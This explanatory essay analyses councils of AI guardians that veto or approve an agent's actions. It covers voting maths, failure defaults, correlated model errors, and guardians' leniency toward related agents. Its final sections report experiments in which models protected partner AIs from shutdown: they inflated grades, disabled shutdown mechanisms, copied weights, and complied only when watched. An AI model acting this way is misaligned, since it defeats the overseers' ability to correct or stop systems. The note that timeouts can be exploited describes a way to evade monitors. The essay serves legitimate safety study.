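The cost of each kind of error determines whether to add a guardian with a veto. Let d be the share of actions that are dangerous, L the cost of letting one through, and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. When n guardians can already veto, one more lowers the miss rate by mⁿ(1 − m) and raises the false-block rate by f(1 − f)ⁿ. Leaving aside the cost of running it, the extra guardian pays when d × L × mⁿ(1 − m) exceeds (1 − d) × B × f(1 − f)ⁿ. Rearranged, the condition is:

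L / B > [(1 − d) / d] × [f(1 − f)ⁿ] / [mⁿ(1 − m)]

With the numbers in the example, a second guardian with a veto is worth adding if a miss does more than about 14 times as much harm as a false block. The threshold rises to 83 times for a third guardian and about 480 times for a fourth. If a false block wastes two minutes of a developer's time, the third guardian is worth adding when the harm from a miss is equivalent to losing more than about three hours of work.

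Adding a second guardian with a veto is useful if, when the two guardians disagree, it is better to block the decision than to let it go ahead. Otherwise, the second veto only gets in the way. Sah and Stiglitz (1985) derived this condition in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* for companies deciding whether a project needs approval from two reviewers.

The figure of 83 is also the threshold above which a single objection from any of three guardians should block an action. Majority rule works better when the value is lower. The threshold falls as dangerous actions become more common. If 200 in 10,000 actions were dangerous instead of 20, it would be about eight.

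In theory, larger councils do even better. A council of five that blocks an action when at least two guardians object would let through 0.07 dangerous actions and block 1.6 harmless ones. That is fewer misses than any three-guardian council in the table, and close to the fewest false blocks. Sah and Stiglitz argue that enough reviewers, properly arranged, could make perfect decisions as long as each does better than chance, and that only cost prevents this. Builders should be suspicious of this result because it holds only if each new reviewer's errors are independent of the others'.

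The formulas also assume that guardians vote the same way under every rule, but they might not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a juror who knows that one vote matters only when the others are evenly split may treat that split as evidence and vote against their own judgment. Similarly, a guardian that knew one objection would block an action could reason that its objection matters only if the other two approved, which suggests that the action is safe. It might then stay quiet about a danger that only it had noticed. Builders can reduce this risk by not telling the guardians the voting rule.

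### When a guardian is silent, late or broken

The figures so far assume that every guardian answers. A missing vote counts as no objection under veto power and as no approval under approval power. The effect depends on whether the guardians fail separately or together. Suppose each of the three is unavailable 1 percent of the time, at different moments. With veto power, the miss rate rises only from 0.49 to 0.57 percent, because the other two guardians can still veto. With approval power, false blocks rise from 1.2 to 4.1 percent. But if one outage takes down all three for 1 percent of the time, veto power lets every dangerous action through until they return, and the miss rate triples to 1.5 percent. With approval power, the same outage blocks every action, and false blocks rise to 2.2 percent.

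Veto power also gives attackers a reason to cause outages, because someone who can make the guardians time out, perhaps with a very long command, doesn't have to deceive them.

OpenAI gave its single guardian approval power. *Add guardian approval MVP*, a description of a change to the Codex software, says that the system blocks the action if the guardian times out, fails to start or returns unreadable output. According to OpenAI, Codex reports a timeout to the agent separately from a denial, with a message that a timeout alone doesn't show the action to be unsafe. This distinction is useful because an agent that mistook a timeout for a denial might abandon a good plan.

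Sometimes, however, blocking an action by default is riskier than allowing it. If a faulty program is overwriting customer records and the agent proposes to stop it, more records are lost while the agent waits for a vote. A builder could allow such actions by default but require approval for deletions. With a short voting deadline, an objection may arrive after a folder has already been deleted, but a longer deadline slows down every action.

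Majority rule works better than unanimity when votes are missing. If an action needs two approvals out of three, one guardian can crash without stopping all work. No default for counting missing votes protects against a guardian that is stuck on "approve", because its votes look valid. To find that fault, someone has to give each guardian actions known to be dangerous and check that it objects.

### Designs with several members

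There appears to be no published record of a council that votes on a working agent's actions in everyday use. Researchers have built prototypes and proposed rules, some of which combine several of the arrangements above.

*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the most detailed rule. Its system rejects an action if any member with a veto rejects it, or if total rejections reach a set number. If neither happens and enough members approve, the action runs. The system escalates everything else.

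The prototype has seven members. Two check the action against written policy, two check what other systems depend on the target, one assesses risk, one simulates the result, and one brings in a person. A low-risk action needs three approvals from at least two kinds of member, and a high-risk action needs four from at least three kinds. For protected resources, the dependency checkers and the member that brings in a person can also veto the action. The system rejects unreadable votes and escalates the decision if a required kind of member doesn't answer.

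He and Yu tested the prototype on 10,000 synthetic actions in a simulated cloud service. It blocked or escalated all 2,400 unsafe ones, while a simple policy check let 336 through. In 200 of the unsafe cases a member returned malformed output, and 61 of these would have gone ahead if one member's approval had been enough. The test shows that the system enforces its rules, but not that its members judge well in unfamiliar situations. The members responded in 24 milliseconds on average, which suggests that they were mostly conventional programs rather than language models reasoning about each case.

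The prototype is also designed to stop an agent from getting approval for one command and then running another. Once a command is approved, the agent receives a temporary credential that works only for that action and resource. The system refused all 300 attempts to use a credential for something else or after it had expired.

If three guardians each look for a different danger, only one of them is likely to notice any given problem. When one objection is enough to block an action, the council's miss rate stays at 17 percent instead of falling to 0.49 percent, while false blocks still rise to 1.2 percent. Under majority rule, the council would miss about 99 percent of dangerous actions, because the specialist that spots the danger needs a second objection from a guardian that isn't looking for it. A council of specialists therefore needs to give each member a veto, at least over dangers that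 only that member can recognize.

*AIVV* (Kwon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) combines specialist roles with a majority vote. Its council judges fault alarms from a simulated underwater vehicle. Three different language models act as a requirements engineer, a failure manager and a system engineer, and at least two must agree that a fault is real. All three assess the same alarm, so their roles overlap more than those of pure specialists, but the council can still dismiss a fault that only one of them recognizes. The council sees only the readings that a fixed mathematical check flags, so it cannot raise an alarm itself. If the council dismisses an alarm, other models retune a copy of the check. If the copy still flags the reading, the council votes again.

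*The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems* (Lavi, 2026) proposes a protocol in which one failed condition blocks an action even if all the others are met. In Lavi's example, an AI system proposes to suspend a user's account. The account has been flagged repeatedly, its behavior resembles known abuse, and the system's confidence is high. But nobody has checked whether the account was hijacked or whether other users coordinated their complaints. A weighted score might let the strong signals outweigh the missing check. Under Lavi's protocol, the suspension has to wait while the system asks for more information or escalates the decision.

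Lavi presents a proof that no weighted score can guarantee this result, but it assumes that the other signals can reach the passing mark on their own. That assumption fails when each condition is worth one point and the passing mark is the maximum, and the score then gives the same result as the protocol. The sound conclusion is that good marks elsewhere must not be able to offset a failed required condition. The protocol is a formal proposal that has not been tested experimentally, and it treats each condition as simply true or false. If fallible guardians judged ten such conditions, each with a false-block rate of 0.4 percent, they would block about 4 percent of harmless actions.

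Jansen and Verdot (2025), in *QOC DAO*, use the kind of weighted score that Lavi warns about. They propose gradually handing the decisions of a decentralized autonomous organization, a group that votes on proposals and records its decisions through blockchain software, to AI agents. At first, members score each proposal against weighted criteria. Later, AI agents representing different interests do the scoring and people make the final decision. In the last stage, the agents' average scores decide without human review. To resist manipulation, the organization can also discount scores far from the average, but in a council of guardians this could discount the vote of the only guardian that identified a danger.

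Jansen and Verdot tested the scoring on 102 past decisions of an organization called PowerDAO, using one model at a time rather than a council. GPT-4-mini agreed with 67 percent of the decisions and GPT-5 with 52 percent, but GPT-5 approved three of the proposals that members had rejected, compared with 20 for GPT-4-mini. When the researchers gave a wrong approval ten times the weight of a wrong rejection, GPT-5 had the lowest total penalty of the models, 76 against 214 for GPT-4-mini. Weighting errors can therefore reverse a ranking based on agreement, but relying on the weighted score is risky, because a program that rejected every proposal would have scored 70 and beaten all the models.

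A council may also have to allow for members that are faulty or dishonest. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a vote among ten language-model agents, up to two of which may be faulty. The system makes no decision unless at least five agree. In practice, it accepts a verdict that leads by a single vote, although two faulty members could have supplied that lead. The system would have to require a margin of at least three votes to guarantee that the winning verdict also leads among the honest members.

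GenLayer's design is the closest to a council intended for practical use, although its members judge the outcomes of digital contracts rather than an agent's proposed actions. One member, the leader, proposes a result. The others assess the case independently and submit encrypted votes, which they later reveal. A majority can accept the result. Anyone can then appeal to a larger panel, and GenLayer says that appeals can continue until the members agree or the whole pool is involved. If there is no consensus, the case may be marked undetermined or pass to a new leader. Majority rule makes more sense here than for guardians, because a wrong ruling in a contract dispute often harms one side about as much as the opposite mistake would harm the other.

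## When guardians make the same mistakes

If one objection is enough to block an action and the guardians' errors are independent, three guardians that each miss 17 percent of dangerous actions should together miss only 0.49 percent. There are good reasons to doubt that their errors are independent. Suppose the description of the full server doesn't mention that the payroll program reads a file in the old folder every December. All three guardians would approve the deletion, even if different companies had built them, because none of them would have access to that information.

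Guardians' errors are *correlated* if, when one guardian gets a case wrong, the others are more likely to get it wrong too. This can happen because they all lack the same information. For most of the forbidden actions that Yang and colleagues examined, the record didn't contain the rule that the agent had broken, so extra guardians reading the same record would not have found it.

Guardians may also share mistakes because of how their developers made them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made similar errors on 568 forecasting questions, with correlations ranging from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. It suggests this was because the models had overlapping training text, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures. These figures are probably too high to apply to guardians, because an unexpected event makes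 every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, and the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

### Programs written by separate teams

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. Some proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the versions then vote on the output. They hoped that the teams would make different mistakes.

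In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, all from the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. The versions were individually very reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than independent failures would produce. As many as eight failed at once on a few inputs.

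Algirdas Avižienis, who had pioneered the method at the University of California, Los Angeles, disputed the result, as did others there. They argued that the students had not followed the method's rules for specifying, isolating and testing the versions, and that better-run projects had produced few shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only whether failures were independent, and had never said that voting was useless. On average, a majority vote of three versions was more reliable than a single version, but much less reliable than engineers would have predicted by multiplying failure rates together, as the 0.49 percent calculation does.

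Knight, Leveson and Susan Brilliant also examined the faults in the programs. Some programmers had made equivalent logical errors even though they worked separately. Others had made quite different errors that still caused their programs to fail on the same inputs, apparently because those inputs were hard to handle in several ways.

### How many votes a council really has

One way to express the loss is the *effective number of votes*, which is how many independent votes would carry as much information as the council's correlated ones. For k guardians whose errors have an average correlation of r:

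effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula comes from survey statistics, where ten people from one household give a pollster less information than ten strangers do. If each vote's error has variance v, the average of k correlated votes has variance v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k, while the average of n independent votes has variance v/n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives the formula.

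Three guardians have three effective votes if the correlation r is 0, about 1.7 if r is 0.39, and one if r is 1. As the council grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/r, so if r is 0.39, even a council of a thousand would have fewer than 2.6.

The figure of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two of the three datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether the second of two sentences followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. Each dataset supplied 1,000 items, and Kohli counted an answer as correct if most of 100 human annotators had given it.

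| Dataset | Effective votes, of nine | Majority vote correct | Best single model correct | Majority expected with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

The majority barely beat the best single model on one dataset and lost to it on the other two, although an operator would need an answer key to know which model was best. For six of the nine models, removing that model alone would have made the majority more accurate on MNLI. The stable vote-weighting methods that Kohli tried closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the actual and the expected accuracy.

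Agreement among the models was also weaker evidence than it looked. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of the MNLI items, and 9.1 percent of those answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02 percent if the errors had been independent. Every model was wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, though not always in the same way. With independent errors, fewer than one such item would be expected. Some of the 51 may be unfair to the models, because on 22 of them fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the answer labeled correct. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result. On the 179 items where at least 80 percent of annotators agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67.

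Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the options and adding randomness to the answers hardly changed the effective number. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it slightly, to 1.94. On another test, where the models chose the better of two AI responses, it was 1.99.

Kohli also estimated that ten human annotators would have between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models. The estimate treats annotators as interchangeable, drawing ten labels for each item from the pool of 100 rather than following ten particular people through the dataset. That may be reasonable for strangers working alone, but colleagues with the same training might make more of the same mistakes. The method also can't detect a mistake that most annotators share, because it counts the majority's answer as correct. The comparison therefore probably makes people look more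 independent than they are, and it is weak evidence about a review board whose members talk to one another.

None of these tasks involves approving an agent's actions. A council's operator would also need to know two correlations, one for how often guardians miss the same dangerous actions and one for how often they block the same harmless ones, and these could be quite different. A council of similar models might therefore have only about two effective votes, but that figure was not measured on a council.

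The tests are also about majority votes. For a council that blocks an action after a single objection, the closest figure in Kohli's MNLI test is the 5.1 percent of items that all nine models got wrong. The majority was wrong on 28 percent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. A majority of its 15 models answered 84.3 percent of the questions correctly, less than the best model's 90.5 percent, but at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

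That benefit comes with more false blocks. The nine models disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 MNLI items. Guardians would presumably disagree far less often, since auto mode's guardian blocks only 0.4 percent of harmless actions.

### Whether better models err more alike

If models' mistakes became more varied as the models improved, correlated errors would be a passing problem. The largest studies suggest the opposite.

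Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions and a set of resumes that models had rated against job descriptions. When two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On the other leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and accurate models made especially similar errors, even across different companies and architectures.

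On the first leaderboard, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. A company that bought guardians from two suppliers might unknowingly get two that are nearly identical.

A guardian can only allow or block an action, so two guardians that are both wrong about it always give the same wrong answer. The 60 percent figure therefore doesn't apply directly to a council, where the relevant measure is how often guardians are wrong about the same action.

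Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, came closer to measuring this. They had to allow for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. If two models are each right on 90 percent of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, they will both be right on 81 percent and both be wrong on 1 percent, so they will agree on 82 percent. Goel and colleagues measure how far the actual agreement exceeds this:

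similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models actually agreed on 91 percent of the questions, their similarity would be 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. A score of 0 means they are no more alike than independent models of the same accuracy. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

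The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models, the more similar their mistakes. The questions were all multiple-choice, and the study shows a correlation with ability without establishing its cause. (It also found that AI judges favor models similar to themselves, which is a separate problem for a council.)

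More recent tests support the trend only in part. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared the passages that models and human readers marked in texts. As models became more capable, agreement among them rose from 1.4 to 4.4 times the agreement between two readers. According to *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), newer models from different companies also agree more when they score texts, but the scores of two leading models correlated at only 0.61 on one measure. Some of the convergence in that study came from the newer models counting words more accurately. Agreement on correct answers does not weaken a council, so rising agreement alone does not show that shared errors are rising.

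*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) is the main challenge to the trend. Two models can fail on the same questions because they resemble each other, or because those questions are hard for any model. When Jo and colleagues reanalyzed data from the same two leaderboards and accounted for the estimated difficulty of each question, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

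This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because the estimates of difficulty came from the same models' answers. If every model in the sample has the same weakness, the questions that expose it will look hard. For example, when Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, their errors seemed unrelated, but the similarity reappeared when models from other companies were added. On one leaderboard, the researchers could not decide which explanation was right. On the other, which had more varied models, they concluded that some of the similarity was real, since it seemed to follow the models' makers and families.

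Guardians may all make the same mistake because a case is hard for every model or because they had similar training. Both causes affect the council's miss rate in the same way, since the files are gone once all three guardians approve a dangerous deletion. The cause matters more to someone trying to fix the council. A guardian from another developer might catch a mistake that comes from shared training, but it probably won't help with a case that is hard for every model. That kind of case needs more information or a different kind of reviewer.

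### Panels that beat their members

Some panels have done well despite their correlated errors. In 2024 Pat Verga and colleagues proposed replacing a single large judge with several smaller models from different families. Across six datasets, their panel graded AI answers better than one large model did, at less than a seventh of the cost. Kohli considers this consistent with the newer result, because Verga and colleagues compared the panel with a typical judge rather than with its best member. A panel evens out individual quirks, so it can beat its average member much more easily than its best one.

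A panel of models at Amazon apparently did better than its best member. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had seven models check whether product descriptions supported particular claims, such as that a laptop stand was silver. Each model was tested with three different sets of instructions, making 21 configurations. A majority vote across all 21 was right 95.2 percent of the time, compared with 92.1 percent for the best single configuration. The average correlation between their errors was 0.36, so the 21 configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

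Different models helped more than different instructions. Three models with one set of instructions each were right 91.8 percent of the time on average, while one model with all three sets was right 89.9 percent of the time. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between two configurations of the same model and 0.34 between configurations of different models.

The panel's three-point lead is uncertain because of how the dataset was labeled. The original labels came from the process that generated the dataset, and Scarinci and colleagues accepted a label without review whenever the panel's majority matched it, which happened in 88.9 percent of cases. In those cases, the majority was automatically scored as right and any member that disagreed as wrong. An expert checked 400 of the accepted labels and overturned 12, and the researchers estimated that 2.4 percent of all accepted labels were wrong.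 Correcting them would lower the panel's score by about two points and might raise the scores of members that had dissented, so at worst the lead could disappear.

The expert overturned none of the 100 audited cases in which all 21 configurations had agreed. That is much more encouraging than Kohli's 9.1 percent, though a sample of 100 can't rule out an error rate of up to about 3 percent. Whether a product description mentions a color is also a more clear-cut question than whether one sentence implies another. Guardians face both kinds of question. Whether a command deletes a folder is clear-cut, but whether the instruction "clean up the old branches" authorizes the deletion is a matter of interpretation.

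Differences in ability may explain some of the mixed results. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested all 455 groups of three from 15 models. On a hard set of questions, the majority vote scored ten percentage points lower on average than the best model in the group, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. When Chen chose models of similar accuracy, a group of three different models beat three answers from the best model by about 2.7 points. But differences in ability can't explain all of the mixed results, because the configurations at Amazon ranged from 76 to 92 percent in accuracy and their majority vote still came out ahead.

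### A shared blind spot

The 0.49 percent figure can now be recalculated for guardians with a blind spot in common. Suppose all of them miss the same 10 percent of dangerous actions, and each still misses 17 percent overall. Each guardian must then miss about 7.8 percent of the other dangerous actions, because 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.078 is 0.17. If their errors on those other actions are independent and one objection is enough to block, the miss rate for n guardians is:

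miss rate = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.078ⁿ

Three guardians would miss 10.04 percent, about 20 times the original figure. Five would miss 10.0003 percent. The rate can't fall below 10 percent, however many guardians the company adds.

| Voting rule for three guardians | Miss rate, independent errors | Miss rate, shared blind spot | Dangerous actions let through, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One objection blocks | 0.49% | 10.04% | 2.0 instead of 0.1 |
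| Two must object | 7.7% | 11.5% | 2.3 instead of 1.5 |
| All must object | 42.8% | 29.4% | 5.9 instead of 8.6 |

Shared mistakes weaken the strictest rule most, because it relies on one guardian catching what the others miss. The most lenient rule works better, because guardians that make the same mistakes also tend to object to the same actions.

A blind spot also changes which rule is best. Letting any of the three guardians block an action now beats majority rule only if a miss does more than about 390 times as much harm as a false block, up from 83 times, provided false blocks remain independent. Adding a fourth guardian with a veto is worthwhile only if a miss does more than about 5,000 times as much harm, up from about 480. Each new veto stops nearly as many harmless actions as before but catches very few dangerous ones, so the company would do better to look for the blind spot than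 to add a guardian.

The size of the blind spot in this example is invented, and it can't be calculated from the effective number of votes. Each pair of guardians has a correlation of 0.54, which gives the council 1.4 effective votes. But three guardians with the same individual miss rates and the same correlations could together miss from 4.1 to 10.5 percent of dangerous actions, depending on how often all three fail at once. Chen proves more generally that for three or more models, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all of them are wrong at once.

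Real models all fail together more often than the correlations between pairs of models suggest. Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2 percent, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent. The gap grew as Chen added models. The true rate is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems, but 18 models also all failed the same five of 63 hard programming problems.

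When 79 graduate-level science questions were multiple-choice, at least one model got each of them right. When Chen removed the options and the models had to write their own answers, there were ten questions that every model got wrong. With only a few options to choose from, some model will often guess correctly. A guardian has only two options, approve or veto, but that may not protect a council in the same way, because a guardian that notices nothing wrong approves the action instead of guessing.

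The company would therefore have to test its guardians together on the same dangerous actions and count how many actions get past every guardian. For the company to show with 95 percent confidence that the joint miss rate is below 0.49 percent, the council would have to catch all of about 600 dangerous actions, far more than the 52 in Anthropic's set of real overstepping actions.

Reducing the correlation between guardians may also help less than expected. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for how often two overseers both accept a false claim. In terms of guardians with miss rates m₁ and m₂:

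joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

The first term is the joint miss rate for independent errors, and the second is the amount that correlation adds. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models, reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity. With one method, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for mixed-family pairs, at 8.9 percent compared with 9.8 percent. With another method, the correlation was also lower for mixed-family pairs, but the share was slightly higher, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4 percent.

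If two guardians each miss 17 percent, lowering the correlation between their misses from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the joint miss rate from 8.0 to 6.6 percent. Lowering each guardian's miss rate to 10 percent, with the correlation still at 0.36, would reduce the joint miss rate to 4.2 percent. A company that replaces a good guardian with a worse one from another developer could easily end up with more misses.

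Sending split votes to the administrator doesn't solve the problem either. Of the 20 dangerous actions in the example, about four would split the three guardians, and a perfect administrator would stop all of those. The two in the blind spot would get three approvals and go ahead without the administrator ever seeing them.

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They asked models separately about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is larger than 72 and that it is smaller. If two models accept both claims, they must share at least one error. On three of the datasets, 8 to 37 percent of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone could prove an error rate of 2 to 11 percent. The check can't detect models that are consistently wrong. For example, three guardians that had no information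 about the payroll file would all accept the claim that deleting the folder was safe and reject the claim that it was dangerous.

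## When guardians favour the AI they judge

Three guardians that have no information about the payroll file make an honest mistake when they approve the deletion. But a guardian could have that information and still approve the deletion because it is lenient toward the agent that requested it. The leniency could come from bias, a tendency to protect the agent, or collusion with it.

A guardian is biased if it rates work more highly when the work resembles its own. Testers can show this bias by giving the same work to guardians that are related and unrelated to the AI that produced it, then comparing the verdicts.

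A guardian is protective if it shields another AI from harm without being told to. Suppose a company retires any agent that is blocked five times in a month. A protective guardian would object less often to an agent that has already been blocked four times. Testers detect this by keeping the work and the guardian the same and changing only what a bad verdict would do to the agent.

Collusion takes at least two parties, each of which does its part because it expects the other to do the same. For example, a guardian might approve an agent's deletions because the agent will later review some of the guardian's own work. Lenient votes alone don't prove collusion, since a biased or protective guardian would cast them too. Testers would have to show that the leniency depends on the partner, for instance that it stops when they swap in an agent that doesn't return the favor.

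### Bias toward familiar work

A model that prefers its own family's answers isn't necessarily biased, because those answers may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that overlooking this can be badly misleading. In the study, models from four open-weight families (whose developers publish the models themselves) made 9,312 judgments comparing answers from the same four families. No model judged its own answers.

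The researchers measured each judge's bias by how much more support its family's answers got from it than from the other three judges. By this measure, the Qwen and Yi judges were equally biased, at 7.6 percentage points each, and the average for all four families was 6.7 points. Comparing only the support a judge gave to its own family's answers and to the others gave a different result. The Qwen judge looked strongly biased, with a gap of 16 points, and the Yi judge seemed to have no bias. This was because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, so judges from every family tended to support Qwen.

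Judges still favoured answers from their own model family after the researchers used human ratings to control for quality. Familiarity may explain much of this preference, because judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and adjusting for this shrank the effect by 61 percent. The judges were also inconsistent in a way unrelated to family, picking a different winner in 55 percent of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

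A model that chooses its own wrong answer over a right one may be guessing rather than favouring itself, since a model that got a question wrong may not recognize the right answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. A judge that is only guessing will choose the other model's answer just as often. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 percent of the apparent self-preference remained with this control.

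The remaining bias varied between models, and some larger models kept much of it. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B was 23 percentage points more likely to choose its own wrong answer than another model's. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 0.3 points. On news summaries, GPT-4 instead preferred other models' inferior summaries to its own inferior ones by about 20 points.

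Other recent results conflict. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions, and every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. The judges favoured answers from models in their own family by about the same amount. Showing them which model had written each answer reduced the effect by about 8 percent, so hiding the agent's name from a guardian would probably do little. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after controlling for quality and leaving out two judges with inflated ratings. Probably only some models have the bias, and it is usually much smaller than the raw figures suggest.

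None of these judges decided whether to allow a command. Auto mode's guardian sees commands without the agent's explanations, and a one-line deletion command has little style for it to recognize. Auto-review's guardian also reads the agent's progress updates, so a familiar style could affect it more.

Even a bias of a few percentage points would matter to a council. Suppose that unrelated guardians miss 17 percent of dangerous actions and guardians from the agent's own family miss 23.7 percent, a difference of 6.7 points. This is a guess, since Awuni and colleagues measured preferences between answers, not misses. If the guardians' errors are otherwise independent, three unrelated guardians voting by majority miss 7.7 percent of dangerous actions. Replacing one of them with a guardian from the agent's family raises that to 9.6 percent, and replacing all three raises it to 14.2 percent.

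### Protecting another AI from shutdown

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested whether a model would protect another AI when honest work would get that AI shut down. The eight models tested were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and three from Chinese companies (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7).

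The supplement to the team's follow-up paper, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes the scenarios. Each model worked for a fictional company called OpenBrain. According to its memory file, it had played 47 rounds of trust games with a second agent, whose trust score was 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. The model then received an ordinary office task. In one scenario, it had to grade 20 of the partner's answers, which deserved a failing score, and company policy was to shut down any agent that scored below a set threshold. In another, it had to move recent files off a server that the company was about to retire. That server also held the partner's weights, the numbers that make up a model, but the weights file was too old to qualify.

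All eight models protected the partner in some way without being asked. They inflated its scores, disabled the shutdown mechanism, copied its weights to another server, or followed the policy only when they believed people were watching. They did this most for trusted partners, but also for uncooperative ones.

The rates varied widely by model and task. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Flash disabled a trusted partner's shutdown mechanism in 99.7 percent of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the partner's weights in up to 97 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the partner deserved an appeal. Having a partner also made models more protective of themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 percent of trials with a partner and 1 percent without one.

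The most dramatic of these figures have little bearing on a council, because a guardian that can only vote can't copy weights or change settings. Grading is much closer to a guardian's job. For the grading tasks, Potter and colleagues measured how often a model inflated the score, then subtracted how often it did so when the policy didn't mention shutdown. The partner's answers were the same in both versions, so the difference reflects what was at stake for the partner, not the model's preference for its style.

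Open refusals can also cause trouble for a council. Claude Code treats a guardian's refusal to answer as a block, which is the safe outcome if the agent wants to delete a folder. But if the proposed action is to shut down a faulty agent, the same rule keeps it running.

### Criticisms and replications

A model may have been role-playing, since a fictional company and a file full of trust games resemble the start of a story about loyal robots. Potter and colleagues list role-play as one possible explanation, along with patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm picked up in safety training, and a genuine motive to preserve other models. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Kahn that the team doesn't know the cause but that the practical implications are the same whatever it is. She is partly right, since a guardian that is role-playing can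 approve a dangerous action just as easily as one that isn't. But the cause could still matter in practice, because a role-playing guardian might stop playing the role when its input is a routine server log with no hint of friendship.

The wording of the instructions may also matter. Google DeepMind researchers reported in March 2026 that models hardly ever schemed to save themselves unless the prompt stressed how important their goal was. Song replied that the peer-preservation prompts had no such language. Those prompts did say that the model needed no permission to complete its task and couldn't ask for clarification, which might encourage it to act on its own. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials in which models sometimes blocked their own shutdown to finish a task. How often they did so depended on how clearly the prompt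 told them to allow shutdown and where in the prompt that instruction appeared.

Song's team designed the follow-up experiments to answer such criticisms. One version removed the language about permission. Others replaced OpenBrain with the model's real developer, or replaced the trust games with chats about weather and astronomy. The team also gave some models a partner from a different model family. To check whether the models were only rescuing valuable property, the team replaced the partner's weights with a customer database. Another version stated outright that the company no longer needed the files. The team concludes in the paper's full title that models resist the shutdown of others "in defiance of user instructions".

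The team also moved the file tasks into Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two ordinary tools for running coding agents. Kahn reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied the partner's weights there too. The behavior is therefore less likely to have come from the team's own test software, although the company and the partner were still invented. In 16 runs, the agents noticed that the supposed weights were almost entirely zeros, but the researchers saw no major change in the agents' later behavior.

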